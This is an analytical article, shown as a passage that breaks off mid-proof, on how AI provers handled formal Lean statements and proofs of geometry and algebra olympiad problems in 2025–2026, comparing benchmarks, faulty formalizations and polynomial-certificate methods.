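The conclusion fails because D lies to the left of A and both F and B lie to the right, so the angle DAF is 180° and the angle FAB is 0°.

The opposite sides AB and DC of this figure differ in length, so by the usual definition it is not even a flat parallelogram. If the translation had required the vector from A to B to equal the vector from D to C, the statement would have been true for flat figures too. In a flat figure, B, C and D lie on one line, and a circle meets a line in at most two points, so two of the three coincide. C and D differ because F lies strictly between them. If B = C, then A = D, which the statement excludes. So B = D, and DAF and FAB are the same angle.

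The experts instead ruled out flat figures, and the prover then proved the theorem. Either repair works, but someone must first notice the gap in the original encoding. A reader who pictures an ordinary parallelogram while checking the Lean code has little reason to look for it.

A second problem in Lean-IMO-Bench, besides the one about the tangent circle, had a faulty formal statement. The problem defines a point T as "the intersection other than P" of two circles and asks for a proof that T moves along a fixed circle as another point, X, moves along a line. The Lean version required only that T lie on both circles and differ from P. For one position of X the two circles coincide, so T can be any point on them except P, and the fixed circle would have to be that shared circle. For another position of X, T can be a point that is not on that circle, so the Lean statement is false. Shen and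 colleagues repaired it by requiring the two circles to be different and the three points that define each circle not to be collinear.

### A sample from a large dataset

Provers can also give a rough estimate of the quality of a dataset too large for people to read. *Euclean* gave Aristotle 100 random statements from its collection of 177,597 geometry problems. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. The other 56 were excluded because Aristotle refuted them, they had a concrete counterexample, or an obvious translation error had made them trivial.

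*Euclean* presents the result as a rough lower bound on the quality of the collection, but it is more informative as an upper bound. If the 56 exclusions were right, at most 44 of the 100 statements were faithful, although all 100 had compiled. Given the sample size, the true share of faulty statements in the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 66%, or between 80,000 and 120,000 statements. The 25 proofs are not a strict lower bound, because a provable statement can still misstate the problem. In the MechGeo test, experts judged that 17 of the 145 proved statements did so.

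## Why did proof construction lag behind?

In 2025, models wrote valid formal statements far more often than valid proofs, even when they had no existing problem to translate. To make training data for LeanGeo, Song and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro 5,000 times to invent and prove a new theorem, showing it five theorems from their library each time. Lean accepted 89% of the statements as well formed, but only 14% of the answers also contained a working proof. The model chose the theorems itself, so it could not misread a figure or misunderstand a problem. Some of its theorems were probably false and so impossible to prove, but the sixfold gap suggests that proving was difficult in its own right.

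Researchers have attributed the lag to long proofs, auxiliary constructions, faulty statements, limited libraries and training data, and tests that allowed no feedback from the proof assistant. Some of these causes matter much more than others.

### Long proofs

The kernel rejects a whole proof if any step fails. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a proof of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step proof succeeds about 36% of the time, and a 40-step proof about 13%.

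This model is too simple, partly because problems differ in difficulty. If a prover gets 99% of steps right on half of the problems and 91% on the other half, its average is still 95%, but it completes 48% of the 20-step proofs instead of 36%.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model's errors concentrate on a few key decisions, while the routine parts are nearly always right. If a proof has two such decisions and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds about 49% of the time, whether the proof has 20 steps or 40. The argument is about generated text in general, and Arbuzov and colleagues have not yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark. The 49% figure also assumes that errors are independent. According to *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), small errors can spread through a long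 output, so accuracy on repetitive tasks falls faster than it would with independent errors.

Finally, the formula assumes that the prover never corrects a step. If it could detect each failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the 20-step proof 95% of the time.

In *GeoLaux*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how models' performance on geometry problems changes with solution length, though the solutions were in ordinary language. They tested 23 multimodal models on illustrated problems from Chinese high-school entrance exams, with official solutions of up to 24 steps. OpenAI's o4-mini graded every step, and a solution counted as flawless only if the answer and all the steps were right. For 18 of the models, the share of flawless solutions on the longest problems was less than half that on the shortest.

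The table compares four models' results with the formula's predictions (in brackets). The predictions use an estimate of p from each model's success on the shortest problems and assume typical lengths of 3, 6.5, 10.5 and 15 steps for the four groups.

| Flawless solutions (%) | 1–4 steps | 5–8 steps | 9–12 steps | 13–24 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9 | 76.2 (72) | 76.0 (59) | 50.0 (47) |
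| o4-mini | 78.3 | 70.3 (59) | 70.2 (42) | 63.4 (29) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 72.2 | 53.4 (49) | 34.9 (32) | 17.7 (20) |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.2 | 9.9 (4) | 5.8 (0.5) | 4.3 (<0.1) |

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking followed the formula closely, while the other three models did better than the formula predicts. The result for o4-mini is hard to interpret because the model graded its own solutions. It also often used coordinates, so the length of the official solution is a poor measure of the work it did. GPT-4.1 seems to have been able to solve a few problems almost regardless of length and unable to solve many others at all.

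Proof length therefore helps explain why success falls from easy to hard problems, but not why it is low even on the easy ones. GPT-4.1 failed on almost four in five of the problems with at most four steps, even though it did not have to write any Lean.

### Auxiliary constructions

A textbook proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal begins by adding a point the theorem never mentions, the midpoint of the base. Joining it to the apex splits the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, and therefore matching angles. In Lean, the prover has to introduce the midpoint, prove the required properties and then use them. Choosing a construction is also hard. Fu and colleagues note that a figure with n points, lines and circles allows n³ possible constructions, or 8,000 when n is 20.

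Harder problems in MATP-BENCH are more likely to need an auxiliary construction. He et al. found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 also attempted constructions more often on harder problems, but very few of the resulting proofs succeeded. They conclude that models can introduce auxiliary lines but cannot use them to advance a proof.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the auxiliary constructions. Proofs with constructions are mostly proofs of harder problems, on which nearly every attempt failed. At competition level, the six models solved 9 of 696 model-problem pairs in Lean. Proofs with constructions would probably have a low success rate even if the constructions themselves caused no difficulty.

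Fu and colleagues ran a more direct test. They annotated the official auxiliary lines, which 41.8% of their problems need, and compared models working alone with models given the lines in words and in the figure.

| Model | Drew auxiliary lines, alone (%) | Drew them, with the lines supplied (%) | Flawless when it drew them, alone (%) | Flawless when it drew them, with the lines supplied (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
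| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6 | 83.6 | 72.5 | 82.1 |
| o3 | 10.0 | 41.4 | 57.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.6 | 56.4 | 35.6 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4.1 rarely used the correct lines even when it was given them. When it did, only 8% of its solutions were flawless. Its main difficulty was evidently the argument that follows the construction, as He and colleagues suspected. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew lines about three times as often when it had the right ones, and then usually finished the solution. For a stronger model, finding the line was a larger part of the problem. The last two columns cover different sets of problems, so they give only a rough idea of how much the hints helped.

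A prover can also avoid auxiliary lines by working in coordinates. o3 seems to have tended to work this way, since its overall score fell when Fu and colleagues supplied auxiliary lines. Shen and colleagues point out that algebraic methods depend less on constructions but can produce very large systems of polynomials when applied to a whole figure.

Auxiliary constructions matter most for olympiad problems. They can't be the main reason for the low scores on school problems, because more than half of the entrance exam problems that Fu and colleagues collected don't need any.

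### Statements that nobody could prove

If a model leaves out a fact that only the figure shows, such as that two lines are parallel, its formal theorem may be false. In that case, the proof fails because of a translation error rather than a weakness in proving.

He and colleagues sorted the errors that three of the models they tested made in Lean when writing both the statement and the proof. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors, 24.9% were invalid or unproved proof steps, 23.8% were missing preconditions or hidden assumptions, and 23.3% were failures to formalize information given in the problem or its figure. GPT-4.1's errors had a similar distribution.

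The two kinds of missing information make up 47.1% of Claude's errors, almost twice the share of invalid steps. This is some evidence against the view of He and colleagues that proof construction is the main bottleneck, but it does not refute it. A missing precondition can be a hypothesis absent from the statement or a condition that the proof should have established before applying a theorem, so errors in the statement could be anywhere from about a quarter to about half of the total. The percentages are also shares of errors, not of failed problems. An attempt with a faulty statement may contain a proof that would fail even if the statement were corrected.

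Claude's first formal statement in Lean was acceptable for 38.2% of the problems, and its first complete answer succeeded for 1.5%. If all its statements had been right, and it had proved the additional ones at the same rate, it would have succeeded on about 4%. By this rough estimate, faulty statements lowered Claude's success rate by a factor of two or three, but even with perfect statements it would have failed in about 96% of its first attempts.

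The stronger the prover, the more proofs it loses to false statements. A weak prover would have failed on most of them even after correction, whereas a strong one would have proved nearly all of them.

### Why the two scores cannot be divided

That estimate divided one score by another, which is defensible for a single attempt but not for the main published scores, which allow ten. Suppose a model writes a faithful statement in 30% of its attempts and proves a faithful statement 5% of the time. It then does both in 1.5% of its attempts. Over ten attempts, it writes at least one faithful statement for 97% of the problems and both writes and proves one for 14%.

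The model has a 5% chance of proving a correct statement in one attempt and a 40% chance in ten. Dividing the 14% end-to-end success rate by the 97% chance of producing at least one faithful statement in ten attempts gives about 14%, which matches neither figure. In the end-to-end task, only about three of the ten attempts start from a faithful statement, while a model given the correct statement could use all ten attempts to prove it.

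In MATP-BENCH, the competition problems were the easiest to state and the hardest to prove. The scores for stating and proving come from separate answers, which He and colleagues judged by different standards. The ratios of one in six, one in seventeen and one in forty for the three levels show that proving became harder relative to stating, but they do not measure the chance of proving a correct statement. Measuring that requires giving the model the correct statement, as Song and colleagues did in their benchmark.

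### Proving correct statements with a library at hand

Song and colleagues attribute the poor results on MATP-BENCH partly to Lean's lack of a comprehensive library of geometry theorems. Mathlib treats geometry algebraically, and they think it helps little with arguments based on a figure.

Aristotle's proof of a tournament problem, reproduced in *Euclean*, gives an idea of the extra work. In triangle ABC, AB = AC. The point P on BC satisfies BP = √3 and CP = 1, and the angle BAP is twice the angle CAP. The task is to show that AP = √2. By hand, the law of sines and the equality of AB and AC give

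BP/CP = sin(BAP)/sin(CAP) = 2 cos(CAP)

so cos(CAP) = √3/2 and the angle CAP is 30°. The angle at A is then 90°, and the rest is a short calculation.

Aristotle's proof of the first equality alone takes more than a hundred printed lines. Mathlib has the law of sines for a triangle, but the prover still had to show that the two angles at P add up to 180° and rule out collapsed triangles. One line of a school solution can therefore become many Lean steps, each of which can fail.

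To test models with better tools, Song and colleagues built LeanGeo-Bench, a set of 122 formal geometry problems. The models received the correct formal statement, all the theorems in the LeanGeo library, a description of its language and examples of corrected errors. An SMT solver could supply the facts that people read off a figure. The table shows the share of problems solved in one, two and four attempts.

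| Model | One attempt (%) | Two attempts (%) | Four attempts (%) | Problems solved in four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.21 | 22.95 | 27.05 | 33 |
| Grok 4 | 16.39 | 21.31 | 24.59 | 30 |
| o4-mini | 19.67 | 21.31 | 22.13 | 27 |
| Claude 4 | 4.92 | 9.02 | 10.66 | 13 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.02 | 9.02 | 9.84 | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.28 | 4.10 | 5.74 | 7 |

No model solved any of the 62 olympiad-level problems, 43 of which come from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini proved 33 of the other 60, which were easier. It did particularly well on the 20 that Gemini 2.5 itself had generated, and having generated them may have given it an advantage.

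This is the clearest evidence that olympiad geometry was hard to prove in 2025, regardless of the quality of the statements. A larger library did not solve the problem either, but the models had to learn an unfamiliar language from the prompt. Song and colleagues suspect that the prompt's length also hurt performance.

### What training on geometry added

Provers also had little geometry to train on. NuminaMath-LEAN, a large collection of competition problems in Lean, left out geometry and combinatorics "because of their difficulty of formalization". Such collections contain mostly algebra and number theory.

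The *Euclean* project tested how much geometry data would help Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover for Lean with 8 billion parameters. Without any geometry-specific training, the model proved 13.6% of the project's 177,597 machine-translated statements in one attempt each. It proved 15.1% after training on its own successful proofs, and 15.0% when trained instead on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same theorem.

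The gain is small, but luck alone doesn't explain it, since two runs of the original model gave 13.62% and 13.58%. The model trained on successful proofs solved 5,635 statements that the original had missed, but failed on 2,988 that the original had proved. The training proofs came from the same collection used for evaluation, which could inflate the result. On 768 competition problems kept out of training, the number solved rose from 53 (6.90%) to 59 (7.68%). After similar training, another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, improved from 13.4% to 15.0% on half of the large collection.

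According to *Euclean*, the gain was modest because general provers produce few successful geometry proofs to train on. But 13.6% of the collection is about 24,000 proofs, so a shortage of proofs is probably not the only reason. The model could already find these proofs, so they may have taught it little about the problems it could not solve.

Faulty statements also make these scores harder to interpret. More than half of the 100 statements that Aristotle attempted appeared to be faulty. False statements made a perfect score impossible, while statements that a translation error had made trivial could inflate the score. Aristotle still proved a quarter of the sample, not counting trivial statements, so Goedel-Prover-V2 was leaving many provable statements unproved.

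Song and colleagues got a larger improvement from training. They started with theorems that Gemini had invented and proved, then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for proofs that Lean accepted. With one attempt per problem, its success rate on their benchmark rose from 2.52% to 10.92%, or from about 3 problems to 13. The model had to learn LeanGeo's language almost from nothing, whereas Goedel-Prover-V2 already knew Mathlib, so learning basic vocabulary probably accounts for much of this gain. Unfamiliarity with the language was therefore part of the difficulty, but the trained model still failed on about nine in ten problems.

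### One answer without feedback

Error messages would expose many of the mistakes that language models make in Lean, but the models in MATP-BENCH received none. *MathAdv* (2026), which compares failed and successful Lean proofs, describes models that use plausible names for theorems that do not exist. Other models choose a command that is valid Lean but cannot prove the current claim. In successful proofs, the model either finds the right Mathlib theorem or builds the argument step by step while tracking the remaining goals, which is hard without seeing them.

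In MATP-BENCH, the weaker models also made many basic coding errors. For Qwen2.5-VL, 11.3% of errors were missing or wrong library imports, and 10.6% were undeclared or incorrect variables and definitions. Together, these coding errors were more common than invalid proof steps (15.6%). A compiler reports these coding errors immediately, often with the line number.

Comparing scores in ordinary language with scores in Lean gives a better idea of how much the Lean format lowered scores. Four models were tested in the same version on both GeoLaux and MATP-BENCH.

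| Model | Flawless solutions in ordinary language, GeoLaux (%) | Statement and proof in Lean, high-school problems in MATP-BENCH, ten attempts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 58.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 54.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 9.3 |

In ordinary language, o1 and Gemini solved school geometry problems flawlessly about four times as often as GPT-4.1, but they did no better in Lean. Qwen2.5-VL also beat GPT-4.1 in ordinary language, but succeeded less than a quarter as often as GPT-4.1 in Lean. If weak geometric reasoning had been the main obstacle, the better reasoners should have had a clear lead in Lean too. The main obstacle was most likely the difficulty of writing an entire valid Lean file without feedback. The problems in the two tests differ, and o1 was tested on only a 330-problem sample of GeoLaux, but these differences are unlikely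 to hide a fourfold advantage.

GPT-5's large gain from error messages in *IndiMathBench* supports this explanation, but the gain did not extend to geometry. The geometry problems in that set come from olympiads, and the models probably lacked both the argument and the syntax needed to prove them.

### Difficult proofs and difficult tests

How much each cause contributed thus depends on the level of the problem. For olympiad geometry, most of the lag in 2025 came from the difficulty of proving itself. Models had to find long arguments, often with a useful construction, and they solved none of the olympiad problems in LeanGeo-Bench even when given correct statements and a library.

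For school geometry, the test conditions probably explain more of the lag. Models that could write a correct solution in ordinary language had to translate it into Lean without seeing any error messages, and sometimes the statement they were trying to prove was already wrong. Both conditions lowered the end-to-end score, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model could not solve the problem.

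Limited libraries and scarce training data belong to neither group. They made proofs longer and models less fluent in 2025, but this was because people had written little geometry in Lean, and more work can change that.

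## Is the gap the same in high-school algebra and number theory?

In geometry, some facts appear only in a figure, and formal libraries contain few relevant theorems. Most algebra and number theory problems do not have these obstacles, so results on text-only problems outside geometry help show how much of the gap between stating problems formally and proving them is specific to geometry.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is miniF2F, which has 488 problems from textbooks and from contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and the IMO. Half of the problems form its test set. It has versions for Lean, Isabelle and other proof assistants. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes its scope as high-school algebra and number theory.

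### A benchmark that provers have solved

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) tested five small Lean provers on the formal statements of the 244 test problems, allowing 32 attempts at each. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, from 2024, proved 50.0%. The other four, all from 2025, proved more: Goedel-Prover 58.2%, Kimina-Prover 65.2%, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 73.4% and Goedel-Prover-V2 82.0%.

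These models wrote each proof in one go, without seeing error messages, like the models in MATP-BENCH. But they were trained in Lean and started from a formal statement. Goedel-Prover-V2 had the same advantages on *Euclean*'s geometry statements, but with one attempt at each it proved only 13.6% of them, roughly a third of those that were not faulty.

Seed-Prover, a 2025 system from ByteDance, has the highest score listed in Jiang and colleagues' July 2026 survey. It proved 243 of the 244 test problems (99.6%), so the benchmark is practically solved.

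That score must come from a corrected copy of the benchmark. Ospanov and colleagues found that 13 test statements are unprovable as written, so a perfect prover would score 231 out of 244 (94.7%) on the original. Several corrected copies exist. One is on the *MiniF2F* page of Reservoir, the Lean package registry, and its maintainers say they removed all known false statements and strengthened many others. Scores from different copies are not strictly comparable.

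### Stating and proving in sequence

A contestant starts from a problem in ordinary language, not from a Lean theorem. To imitate this, Ospanov and colleagues had a model translate each problem into a Lean statement, which they passed to a prover. Lean experts then compared the proved theorem with the original contest problem.

Earlier work had reported 97% for translation and about 70% for proof. The abstract gives the best combined result as about 36% in one sentence and 40% in another, but in the results table a stronger pair of models, Kimina-Autoformalizer and Goedel-Prover-V2, reached 49.2%. The table below shows that pair's results on the test set. Ospanov and colleagues also made two corrected versions of the benchmark. The simplified version includes the answer to be proved. The competition version restores the contest wording, so the model often has to find the answer too.

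| Test problems | Statement faithful, according to people (%) | Given statement proved (%) | Statement and proof accepted by Lean (%) | Proved theorem matches the contest problem (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.6 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 49.2 |
| Corrected, simplified | 91.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 69.7 |
| Corrected, competition | 75.4 | 72.5 | 65.6 | 61.5 |

On the original problems, Lean accepted a theorem and proof for 77.5%, close to the 74% expected from multiplying the two separate rates, so running the steps in sequence caused no extra failures. The experts then rejected more than a third of the accepted proofs because the theorems were much easier than the contest problems. Kimina-Autoformalizer translated the original wording about as faithfully as the simplified version, so most of those easy theorems probably came from flaws in the benchmark's wording.

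On the corrected problems, proving was still somewhat weaker than stating when the model knew the answer (74.2% versus 91.0%), and the two were about equal with the contest wording. The gap is far smaller than in MATP-BENCH, where models stated about eleven times as many problems as they solved end to end.

The translator matters as much as the prover. People judged only 62.7% of the test statements from Herald, another translation model, to be faithful, so translation would be the weaker step in any system that paired Herald with Goedel-Prover-V2. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model, formalized 46.3% of the test problems with up to ten attempts and compiler feedback. Lean rejected the statement in about 80% of o4-mini's failures. Its score is similar to those of the general models in MATP-BENCH, which suggests that removing the figures did not make Lean much easier to write.

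The 97% reported for translation came from a language model acting as judge. When Ospanov and colleagues reran that kind of judge with 128 translations per problem, it passed 97% of Herald's problems, but people accepted only 66%. Much of the difference comes from the number of attempts. For Kimina-Autoformalizer, the judge passed 58.6% of test problems after one attempt and 98.4% after 128, while people accepted 88.1% and 90.6%. The judge was therefore too strict with one attempt and too lenient with 128.

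### What was wrong with the statements

Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements. One of the unprovable ones looks harmless:

*Let r be a real number such that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3. Show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778.*

In the proof by hand, t is the cube root of r. Cubing t + 1/t = 3 gives r + 1/r = 27 − 9 = 18, and cubing again gives r³ + 1/r³ = 5832 − 54 = 5778. But Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers to agree with complex analysis, so for negative r the expression r^(1/3) equals half the cube root of |r|. If s is the cube root of |r|, the hypothesis becomes s/2 + 2/s = 3, which s = 3 + √5 satisfies. Then r is about −143.6, so r³ + 1/r³ is negative rather than 5778. Adding the condition 0 ≤ r fixes the theorem. A reader with the school meaning in mind does not think to check this case, like the flat parallelogram.

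Far more statements were too easy than were false. Ospanov and colleagues class 88 as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified. One contest problem asks for the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + CA when A, M and C are nonnegative integers with sum 12. The answer is 112, but the Lean theorem only required proving that the expression is at most 112, which would also be true with 1,000 in place of 112.

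Another algebra benchmark problem asks for the distance between the two points where the parabola y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean version reduced this to four real numbers and a few equations. The corrected version states it geometrically, defining the parabola and the line as sets of points in the plane. Ospanov and colleagues report that this made the problem much harder for provers.

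After the corrections, every prover's overall score fell, by five to ten percentage points on the simplified version of the test set. Of the 45 test problems that had been excessively simplified, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 36, down from 42, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 10, down from 21. But Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 8 of the 13 problems that had been unprovable before the corrections.

The corrected set may still contain errors. One of its printed examples is a multiple-choice problem whose choices include 0, 1 and 2, but the Lean version lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. A prover can still succeed because the correct answer, 2, is in both lists.

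Such faults are common in other Lean benchmarks too. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used benchmarks and their copies. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of the fault, such as a counterexample. The researchers also found that defects can raise a prover's score as well as lower it.

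### Translation errors without figures

FormalMATH, a set of 5,560 Lean statements from olympiad to undergraduate level, shows that translation often fails even without a figure to misread. Yu and colleagues used small, specially trained models to translate the problems and several language models to judge whether each statement kept its meaning. The team reports that the judges filtered out 60.7% of the statements that compiled.

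The paper's own numbers give a slightly different result. Of all the statements, 92.4% compiled and 32.7% passed the judges, a difference of 59.7 percentage points. The 32.7 is probably a misprint for 31.7, which would make the difference 60.7 and also fit the next step, in which disproofs removed 1.6% and left 30.1%. Either way, 60.7% is a share of *all* statements. The judges rejected about 65% of the statements that compiled.

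A statement was rejected if even one judge objected, so some of the rejected statements were probably fine. But human experts then rejected 28% of the statements that every judge had passed and no prover had refuted. In the end, 21.7% of the original statements survived, less than a quarter of those that compiled.

The finished FormalMATH benchmark also shows that in the spring of 2025 provers still struggled outside geometry on problems beyond miniF2F, which had made them look stronger than they were. The best, a 7-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover, proved 16.46% of FormalMATH with 32 attempts per statement. Results varied widely by field. Goedel-Prover proved 17.47% of the high-school algebra statements but none in discrete mathematics.

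Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) compare the two steps more directly in *PROOFBRIDGE*. They trained a small prover to turn a problem and its written solution into a Lean theorem and proof, and tested it on the 244 miniF2F test problems. With 32 attempts, Lean accepted the output for only about 4 more problems than with the untrained starting model (1.64 percentage points). But the share of problems where Lean accepted the output and the theorem was provably equivalent to the intended one rose by 31.14 points, or about 76 problems. The starting model could evidently already prove theorems, but many of them were not the intended ones. Equivalence checks can be too lenient, as BEq+ showed, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

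Contest algebra also has its own translation problem. Many problems are worded as "find" or "determine", but a Lean theorem has to make a definite claim, so a translator without the solution may guess the answer, and a wrong guess usually makes the theorem false. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured this on 300 competition problems, nearly all of which require an answer. A model working from a single prompt, with feedback, put an answer into 70.9% of its statements, and about half of the guesses they checked were false.

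The SAGE system instead formalizes a problem as a claim that an answer exists, which reduced the guessing to 2.7%. This leaves a loophole, because "find all solutions" can become "there is a set containing exactly the solutions", which is true of any equation and can be proved without any algebra.

On IMO problems in text form, a model judge accepted about 60% of SAGE's statements after one attempt and 84% to 87% after four. Hirtz and colleagues do not separate the results by field.

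### Olympiad problems by field

Lean-IMO-Bench allows a direct comparison between fields because one team of Lean experts wrote all 60 statements by hand. Kung, Song and colleagues introduced it in *LEAP* (2026) because they considered miniF2F saturated. Half of the problems are basic, from below IMO level to medium IMO difficulty, and half are advanced.

LEAP is an agentic prover based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model without special training for Lean. It drafts an argument in words, translates it into Lean and revises the result using error messages. If that fails, it proposes simpler lemmas and writes a Lean proof that leaves only those lemmas unproved (marked `sorry`), so proving them completes the theorem. A language model reviews each plan and rejects lemmas that are no easier than the original goal. LEAP stores lemmas for reuse elsewhere in the search.

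The table gives the number of problems solved, calculated from the published percentages. Numina-Lean-Agent, shown here running on Claude Opus 4.5, is another agentic prover.

| System | Algebra and number theory (30) | Combinatorics (16) | Geometry (14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 separate attempts | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Aristotle | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 25 | 10 | 1 |
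| LEAP | 30 | 10 | 2 |

LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem at both levels, but only one of the six basic geometry problems and one of the eight advanced ones. Shen and colleagues later found that two of the 14 geometry statements were faulty, which still leaves ten failures on sound statements. LEAP was also weak in advanced combinatorics, where it solved only two of eight problems, though it solved all eight basic ones. Geometry was the only field in which every system did poorly even on the basic problems.

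In the first row, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced a complete Lean proof in any field without compiler feedback, so this weakness has little to do with geometry. Giving it a correct proof in words did not raise the number of problems it solved in 128 attempts, which suggests that the main difficulty was writing the Lean. On the 30 basic problems, it solved 11 in a single attempt with up to 20 rounds of compiler feedback, but only 6 in 128 attempts without feedback.

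The low end-to-end scores in MATP-BENCH thus had one cause common to all subjects and another specific to geometry. The common cause was that general models could not reliably write long Lean proofs in a single attempt. By mid-2026, feedback and planning had largely solved that problem in algebra and number theory, where translating a problem into a formal statement had become less reliable than proving it. LEAP proved every correctly formalized problem it was given, while SAGE's first translation of an IMO problem was faithful about three times in five. The comparison is rough, because SAGE ran on a smaller model and its problems were not limited to algebra and number theory.

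In geometry, the same feedback and planning achieved almost nothing. Kung and colleagues attribute this to the known difficulty of olympiad geometry in Lean without specialized tools. Later in 2026, a prover with such tools solved all 14 problems.

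## How did provers catch up on geometry in 2026?

GeoProver solved all 14 geometry problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, two of them after experts had corrected the statements. It is the second half of MechGeo, which Shen and colleagues released in August 2026. Like LEAP, it uses a language model to plan a proof and divide it into lemmas. Its main addition is a dependable way to prove the lemmas that come down to calculation. GeoProver turns them into equations between coordinates, and a computer algebra system, a program for exact calculation with formulas, works out how one equation follows from the others.

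### Proving a theorem with a polynomial identity

In the isosceles triangle, u and v are the vectors from A to B and from A to C. The hypothesis AB = AC means that the polynomial p = |u|² − |v|² is zero. The goal, that AM is perpendicular to BC, came down to q = (|v|² − |u|²)/2 being zero. The two are related by

q = −½ · p

This identity holds for every triangle, isosceles or not. When C was moved to (3, 0) in the earlier example, p was 13 − 18 = −5 and q was 2.5. Since q is always −½ times p, q is zero whenever p is, which proves the theorem. The multiplier −½ is a certificate, meaning data that lets anyone check the result by multiplying out, without knowing how the multiplier was found.

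With several hypotheses p₁ = 0, …, pₙ = 0, the certificate is a list of multipliers c₁, …, cₙ for which q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ. The theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point needs two hypotheses. If H is the point where the altitudes from A and B meet, then

p₁ = (H − A) · (B − C) = 0 and p₂ = (H − B) · (C − A) = 0

The goal is to prove that H is also on the altitude from C, which means q = (H − C) · (A − B) = 0. If you multiply out p₁ + p₂ + q, every term cancels, so q = −p₁ − p₂ and both multipliers are −1.

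Multipliers can be very hard to find but are easy to check. The search usually relies on Gröbner bases, which rewrite a system of polynomial equations in a standard form that makes the search mechanical, though computing them often produces enormous intermediate expressions. Lean's `linear_combination` tactic checks the multipliers simply by expanding both sides of the equation and comparing them.

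GeoProver therefore does the search outside Lean. Shen, Guo and colleagues explain in *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (2026) that Lean stores polynomials in several variables in a form unsuited to computation, so calculating Gröbner bases there is impractical for realistic problems. Their tactics send the problem to an outside program and check its answer in Lean. Lean's older `polyrith` tactic does the same with SageMath, according to *Formalizing Gröbner Basis Theory in Lean* (2026). A bug in the outside program can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem, because a wrong multiplier fails the check. Users of LeanEuclid and LeanGeo, by contrast, have to trust the SMT solver.

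Identities of this kind prove equations. For an inequality, one can look for a sum of squares instead. For example, x² + y² − 2xy is never negative because it equals (x − y)². *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) describes a tactic that automates this. Lean first checks that the polynomial equals the sum of squares, then proves that the sum cannot be negative. GeoProver treats inequalities less systematically, using Lean's own tactics, case distinctions and lemmas about signs.

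### From the plan to the checked proof

GeoProver works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** The language model sees only the Lean statement. It reconstructs the figure and writes a plan in words that lists the lemmas, auxiliary constructions, angle arguments and algebraic identities in order.
2. **Translating selected steps.** A tactic called `to_poly` turns chosen hypotheses and goals into polynomial equations and inequalities. It expresses notions such as "on one circle" through vectors, lengths and dot products, then expands these into coordinates. Every rewriting rule is a proved equivalence, so the translation cannot strengthen or weaken a claim. The other steps stay in geometric form, where Mathlib's theorems apply.
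3. **Finding certificates.** If Lean's tactics cannot prove a polynomial equation, the algebra programs Singular or SymPy look for multipliers, and the model writes the resulting identity as a Lean proof.
4. **Verifying.** An independent verifier compiles the file and confirms that it contains no `sorry` and uses only permitted axioms. A proof must match the given statement exactly, and a counterexample must prove the statement's negation.

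The last stage matters because a language model wrote the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends running some tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run those tests on that code. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let it accept a false theorem.

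Counterexamples are easier to check. For example, in the Lean-IMO-Bench problem about a point T that moves along a fixed circle, the original statement fails at the point (−3/100, 1/25), so Lean can check the counterexample using only fractions.

### Breaking up an olympiad problem

Problem 1 of the 2008 IMO is an example of why the plan comes before the algebra. ABC is an acute triangle whose altitudes meet at H. The circle centered at the midpoint of BC and passing through H meets the line BC at A₁ and A₂. The same construction gives B₁ and B₂ on CA, and C₁ and C₂ on AB. The goal is to prove that all six points lie on one circle.

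A direct translation needs 22 variables, two coordinates for each of 11 points: the three corners, H, the six new points and O, the center of the circle through A, B and C. It also needs 16 quadratic equations: two for the altitudes, six to put the new points on their lines, six to put them on their circles, and two to define O.

GeoProver's plan starts from the observation that the circle must be centered at O, so it is enough to show that O is equally far from all six points. If Mₐ is the midpoint of BC, the first lemma is

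OA₁² = OMₐ² + HMₐ²

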